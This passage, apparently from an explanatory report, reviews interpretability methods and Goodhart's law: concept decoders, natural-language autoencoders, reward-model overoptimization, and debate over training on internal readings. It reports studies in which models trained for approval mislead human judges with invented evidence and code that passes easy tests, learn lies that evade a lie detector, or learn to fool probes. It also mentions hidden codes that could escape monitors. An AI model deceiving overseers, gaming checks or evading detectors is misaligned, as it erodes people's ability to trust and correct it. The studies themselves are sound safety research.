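Designers can also limit the decoder. The Alignment Research Center finds usefulness rewards most plausible when the decoder has little computing power, because it may then be unable to read a complicated code. Another way is to train the decoder first and freeze it, so that it can't learn a code along with the reporter. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this with speakers that wrote their own captions. Human success rose from 81% to 86% for one speaker and from 69% to 75% for another, but fell from 71% to 68% for a third.

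The hospital could similarly train its task head on the concept labels, freeze it, and then let the task loss adjust the concept head. A frozen head with a smooth response would make almost the same prediction for concept outputs of 0.01 and 0.02, so the concept head would have to raise its output much further to change it. But the concept head could still learn to report torn ligaments as fractures.

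### Concepts that get their names afterwards

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder and a decoder to interpret the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training rewards concepts for being useful and uses no concept labels. The encoder compares Llama's activations at each token with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest. The decoder, a lightly modified copy of Llama, uses these to predict the text that follows. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about Llama. Finally, an automated system names each concept from passages where it is strongly active.

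This training uses no labeler whose errors could be passed on, but it also doesn't tie a concept to the name it later receives. In one example, the decoder had to tell that Llama was assuming a male user, and the descriptions of the relevant concepts referred to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The bottleneck can also carry a lot of information. The choice of 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey up to about 196 bits per token, not counting the strength of each concept.

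Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could reveal things that Llama doesn't report when asked:

- **Jailbreaks.** These prompts trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a story about a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For another kind of disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, so the 16 concepts had left out important information.
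- **Secret hints.** Llama received the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked about it later, it tended to invent a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint more often, but it did best without the bottleneck.
- **Injected concepts.** The researchers added directions for concepts such as "oceans" to Llama's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than Llama did. However, the concept descriptions from a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations, were more often directly relevant.

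They also used the named concepts to check the decoder's claims. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. A concept described as relating to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. However, the same description also mentions full stops, so the concept could be active in many ordinary prompts, which weakens this evidence.

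A better-supported case is Llama's error of treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

The decoder's predictions improved steadily during training, but the interpretability of its concepts began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens. Huang and colleagues measured interpretability by how well a model could predict a concept's activity from its description. Sparse autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's predictions also leveled off, while those trained to reconstruct activations with 50 active concepts overtook the Predictive Concept Decoder in interpretability. The researchers suspect that the prediction objective is too easy and gives too little signal. The largest run used only 144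 million tokens, so it provides little evidence about much heavier training.

### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to free text. One language model learns to describe an activation in English, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. This is close to the contest entries in which a second AI guesses the predictor's activations. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

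The objective doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore started both models on summaries written by Claude and penalized the describing model for drifting too far from its initial style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen during training. This is good evidence against codes in the phrasing, but it doesn't rule out messages carried by false claims, because a paraphrase preserves what each claim means. The researchers think hidden codes would probably emerge under enough optimization pressure.

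The descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Removing a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the reward somewhat favors truth. But false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. For example, a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty can still help the second model reconstruct the activation.

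Chalnev's independent version shows even more clearly that a description can identify an activation and still get details of the text wrong. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But for a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on these grounds in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true.

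Showing a model the question can introduce errors, because the model can guess a plausible answer without relying on the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another to answer from that text alone.

Rewarding reconstruction can still reveal information that a model encodes but its answers don't reflect. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B about the age group or native language of a text's author, or about when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This supports the assumption that a network can encode more than its answers reflect, at least for a model of this size.

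Longer training didn't always help. All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind Qwen's math answers, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that training may have replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

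They also combined the reconstruction reward with direct supervision. During 50 extra training steps, an AI judge rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalized false ones. Claims about the text became much more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions mentioned injected concepts less often. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's own reasoning.

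## What happens when a concept output becomes a training target?

Bazzani and Mossing got vague, hedged descriptions when they trained on a judge's score throughout, which looks like a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A concept output becomes a target when designers choose between candidates by its value, or reward a model for raising it, as Madsen and colleagues propose to do with Steerling.

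### Four ways a reading and a fact come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together. To see how they would affect a concept output, suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft reports on wrist scans. A concept output called "supported by the scan" gives each draft a score. The hospital prefers drafts with high scores because it wants drafts whose claims are true of the scan.

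Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If each reading is the truth plus a random error, the draft with the highest reading probably scored that high partly because its error was positive. The readings can be right on average over all drafts and still too high for the drafts the hospital picks.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where the relationship between a proxy and the goal held. Ordinary drafts that give exact measurements may be better supported, so training may have made the output rise with the number of measurements. A draft with forty measurements would then get a very high reading even if most of them were invented. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures to either a learned rule that is too simple or a relationship that actually changes beyond some point.

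Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a correlation as if it were a cause. Drafts that mention an earlier scan might be better supported because the model had more evidence. If the hospital instructs the model to mention an earlier scan in every draft, the readings go up, but the model has no more evidence than before. Setting the activation by hand is the clearest case, since it changes the reading and nothing else about the draft.

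Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goal. A vendor whose pay depends on the readings could search for phrases that raise them. A capable model could do the same if training had given it goals that differ from the hospital's.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to deal with, because the hospital can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high reading. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the reading and what it is meant to measure can change sharply as optimization gets stronger.

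### The best of 1,000 drafts

The size of the discount is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each draft has a truth score and the reader makes an error, and that the two are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

reading = truth + error

The variances add up to 2, so the readings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 drafts has an average reading of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. Truth and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of this on average, and the winning draft's truth score is only 2.29. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, it is:

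expected truth = reading × var(truth) / (var(truth) + var(error))

| Drafts to choose from | Average reading of the best | Average truth of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 1,000 drafts would have a reading of 7.25 but a truth score of only 1.45. The top draft's reading is higher when the reader is worse, so the hospital can't use those readings to judge which reader is better.

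If a concept output's errors follow a bell curve, selecting for higher readings always raises the average true value, but by less than the readings suggest. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, can remove the gain altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, selecting for ever higher readings eventually leaves the average true value where it was before selection.

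For example, suppose the error exceeds any size s (of at least 1) with probability 1/s², and the distribution of truth scores is unchanged. The highest reading among 1,000 drafts is then typically about 38. Truth scores rarely go much above 3, so that reading comes almost entirely from error, and the chosen draft's truth score averages about 0.08 instead of 2.29. With a million drafts, it averages 0.003. The hospital would get a higher truth score, on average, by comparing only ten drafts.

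El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption, probably false for real readers, that the error is independent of the goal.

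Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed failure, which favors passing on a probability rather than an unbounded logit. But a bounded reading can still fail under selection. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that sends the reading to its maximum whatever the scan shows. The chance that a group includes such a draft is about 1% for 10 drafts and 63% for 1,000, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes one.

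### What training is allowed to change

So far the hospital has only picked drafts. It could also train the drafting model to get higher readings, either keeping the reader frozen or letting it change too. The name keeps its meaning if the reader still gives the same reading for the same draft and scan after training.

| Arrangement | How the reading can rise without the fact | Does the name keep its meaning? |
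| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing among drafts | Lucky errors and unusual drafts win | Yes |
| Training the drafting model, with readings from a frozen copy of the original network | The model learns to write what the reader overrates | Yes, but the drafts become less like those the reader learned from |
| Training the layers that a frozen reader takes as input | The activations move, even if the draft stays the same | Not reliably |
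| Training the reader too | The reader's own weights change | No, unless labels hold it in place |

Freezing the reader keeps a concept output true to its name only if the layers below it are frozen too. If the reader can change, training can meet its objective trivially, without changing the draft. For example, adding 5 to the reader's logit raises a reading from 0.5 to 0.993. Training on concept labels counteracts this on the labeled inputs, but not necessarily on others. Leakage from the task loss could go unnoticed as tiny shifts in the readings in either direction, whereas a reward for high readings pushes them all upward.

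Training can also aim for accurate concept outputs instead of high ones. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports accurate concept predictions from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, optionally followed by reinforcement learning. Rewarding accuracy removes the incentive to report a concept as present in every input, but the reward is reliable only if the labels are correct.

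### Reward models

The most detailed measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model is in effect a reader for the concept "people would prefer this answer", and developers train chatbots to raise its score.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model. Then they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the large model's score. They measured optimization by KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

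With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β as constants fitted to the data, the true score R followed these curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both cases the true score rises and then falls while the small model's score keeps rising. With best-of-n, the gain in true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

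Normally distributed noise can't produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which answers move away from those the small reward models had learned to judge. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. Replacing the reward model with a newly trained one at each of k stages should add βd ln k to the final score, if the constants stay the same and the stages' distances are additive.

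The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve predicted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in how often GPT-4 preferred those answers.

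Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not captured in a clean formula. In their model, answers have independent normal scores with standard deviation σ, as in the draft example, and the developer learns about them from M comparisons. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, then:

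gain in true score ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Moving the model further from its starting point is useful only until K reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that, more optimization can't increase truth and may reduce it. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. With p = 1, a thousandfold increase from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, a gain of less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, much smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A concept head also learns from a limited number of labels, so a similar ceiling probably applies to optimizing against its output, although nobody has measured it.

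Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments the penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the true score at a given distance, though they warn that this result could depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can then raise its average score by any amount, while the KL divergence stays near zero, by giving a tiny probability to an answer with an enormous false score.

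Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from an ordinary chatbot looked close to a bell curve, and a search for high-scoring answers found only modestly higher scores. Using the best answer from that search 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 and add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chatbot. They warn that future reward sources could have heavier tails.

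### Human approval

These experiments treated a model's judgments as the truth, so they couldn't measure mistakes in human judgment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured those mistakes directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to earn human approval, then had people judge answers from before and after training. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, both with known correct answers. The judges had 10 minutes for each program and 3 for each answer about a passage.

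The reward for the passage questions came from a reward model trained either on judgments of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. A program earned the reward by passing its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers judges accepted |
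| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the answers, but the models defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the judge accepted a program that passed 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%, failed the judge's first test.

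The judges worked about as hard after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the task and reward, 71% to 90% of the judges made more errors after the training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore explains the effect better than reinforcement learning itself does. It is less clear how large the effect would be with more time, better tools or today's models.

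This adds to the problem of copying labelers' errors. The hospital's labelers missed hairline fractures at a constant rate because the scans didn't depend on what the labelers would accept. If the same people label drafts for "supported by the scan" while the drafting model trains for their approval, their error rate can rise during training even if they work just as carefully.

### A lie detector in the labeling process

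Readings from inside a model might catch lies that human judges miss. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one contradicted by information in the prompt. They used 5% of the pairs to train a lie detector, a simple classifier on a language model's middle-layer activations. The detector then helped label the rest. The simulated labelers gave truthful answers a score of 1, lies the detector caught −1, and lies it missed 2, on the assumption that people prefer a pleasant lie to the truth unless they are warned about it.

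These values make the outcome surprising. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

That is less than the truth is worth once t exceeds one third. Yet with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from its own new answers, models lied in over 85% of answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. Training can find and reinforce the kinds of lies that the detector misses, rather than average lies. The detector was frozen and read the original model's activations, so the evasion came from the wording of the answers.

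The figures below are for three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Answers that were lies after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and doesn't try out new answers. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think DPO may be largely unable to tailor answers to the detector's weaknesses. This limitation makes DPO safer here but also tends to make it less effective as a training method.

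The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, mattered more when the detector was weaker. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO models with a penalty weight below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and larger weights brought lying down toward zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, the weight made much less difference. Raising the detection rate from 68% to 91% only required accepting false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%. The penalty's success is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that it works like early stopping, because the starting model here was mostly honest and changing it less kept it that way.

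Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, training on fixed answers, a strong KL penalty to keep the model close to a trusted honest one, and a separate detector to check the result. The same numbers may not hold under stronger optimization. With the detector that caught 91% of lies, the models seem to have stayed honest partly because the reward model didn't identify the few lies the detector missed. A more powerful reward model with access to the exact rewards generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models are using increasingly weak KL penalties.

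### Internal features as rewards

The most encouraging result comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They trained Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own false statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labeled factual claims as supported or not, and the researchers fitted probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. One pair of probes located claims and flagged the doubtful ones. Gemma then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scored the retractions and corrections.

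The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so changing the trained model's activations could not raise the reward except by changing the text it wrote. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, which made it harder for strange text to get a high reward.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction came from corrections rather than from a more truthful model. Training accounted for 10 of the 58 points, measured when the model wrote without help. Another 13 points came from corrections that resolved a false claim, and 35 came from placing the corrections in the text, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. The original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims when it had the same monitor and its own corrections were placed in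 the text.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not simply say less. In a test on a single training run, Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections and found that the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. This is good evidence that 360 training steps did not ruin the probes, though Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization might.

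The probes also helped select corrections without any training. When used to choose among 256 corrections from the original model, probe scores gave a success rate almost 15 points higher than the scores Gemma wrote when asked to grade them. The probe rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while having Gemini check every correction would have cost an estimated $344,000.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the evaluation would miss any consistent error the probes had copied from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to reduce this risk, but a check by a different grader would be stronger evidence.

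### Should internal readings stay out of training?

Opponents of training on internal readings want to reserve them for checking finished models. If a developer penalizes a "deceptive" reading and it falls, the model may have become honest, or its deception may have taken a form that the reading doesn't detect. The reading alone doesn't show which. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* appeals to a general rule that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A developer who trains on a model's answers can still examine its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still examine the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing further back to examine.

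Critics also worry that if training on a reading appears to solve a problem, a company may adopt the method unless somebody first proves that it causes concealment. The company should instead have to show that it does not. Refitting the reader during training restores the reading only for a while. Each round pushes the model away from one more version of the reader, and the activations may end up in a form that no reader of that type can use.

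Supporters reply that every training method optimizes a proxy, and that no one yet knows whether activations are worse proxies than answers. They may be better for some purposes. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) argues that different internal processes can produce indistinguishable text and so earn the same reward. It proposes a small reward model that scores a model's reasoning by its attention patterns. Supporters also doubt that training on internal readings would sacrifice much, since those readings have not yet been shown to work as safety checks.

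Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple versions of this training fail. If training adjusts the model's weights directly to lower a probe's reading, the model learns to fool the probe. The essay recommends not opposing what the model learns from the data, and choosing methods that make the desired behavior easier to learn than evading the tool that reads the model. In one example, a model trains on math solutions written in pirate slang. The developer breaks each training update into labeled parts and tries to keep the math without the slang. Deleting the slang part fails because the model finds another way to learn it, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms work. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* grants that this approach differs from punishing a bad reading, but leaves open whether the difference is enough.

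Goodfire also suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing. The draft example shows when this would work. Suppose the hospital uses reader A to pick the best of 1,000 drafts, then checks the winner with an equally accurate reader B.

| Share of error variance common to both readers | Reading from A | Reading from B | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
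| Half | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| All | 4.58 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If A's and B's errors are independent, B's average reading equals the truth, and comparing it with A's shows the exaggeration, but if their errors are identical, the readings match and the comparison misses it. Two readers that learned from the same radiologists would be closer to identical errors, the bottom row, even if one were a linear probe and the other a large network.

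The hospital could also use B for selection and pick the draft with the highest average of the two readings. If the readings' errors are independent, this would raise the chosen draft's true value from 2.29 to 2.65. But the hospital would then have no independent reading to show that the draft's average score of 3.97 is too high. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily the hospital can get another reader with different errors.

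A held-out reader must also detect the failures that training produces, which may differ from those its designers tested. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had detected planted faulty code with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did little better than chance on the errors that arose from training on human approval, even after they tried to improve it.
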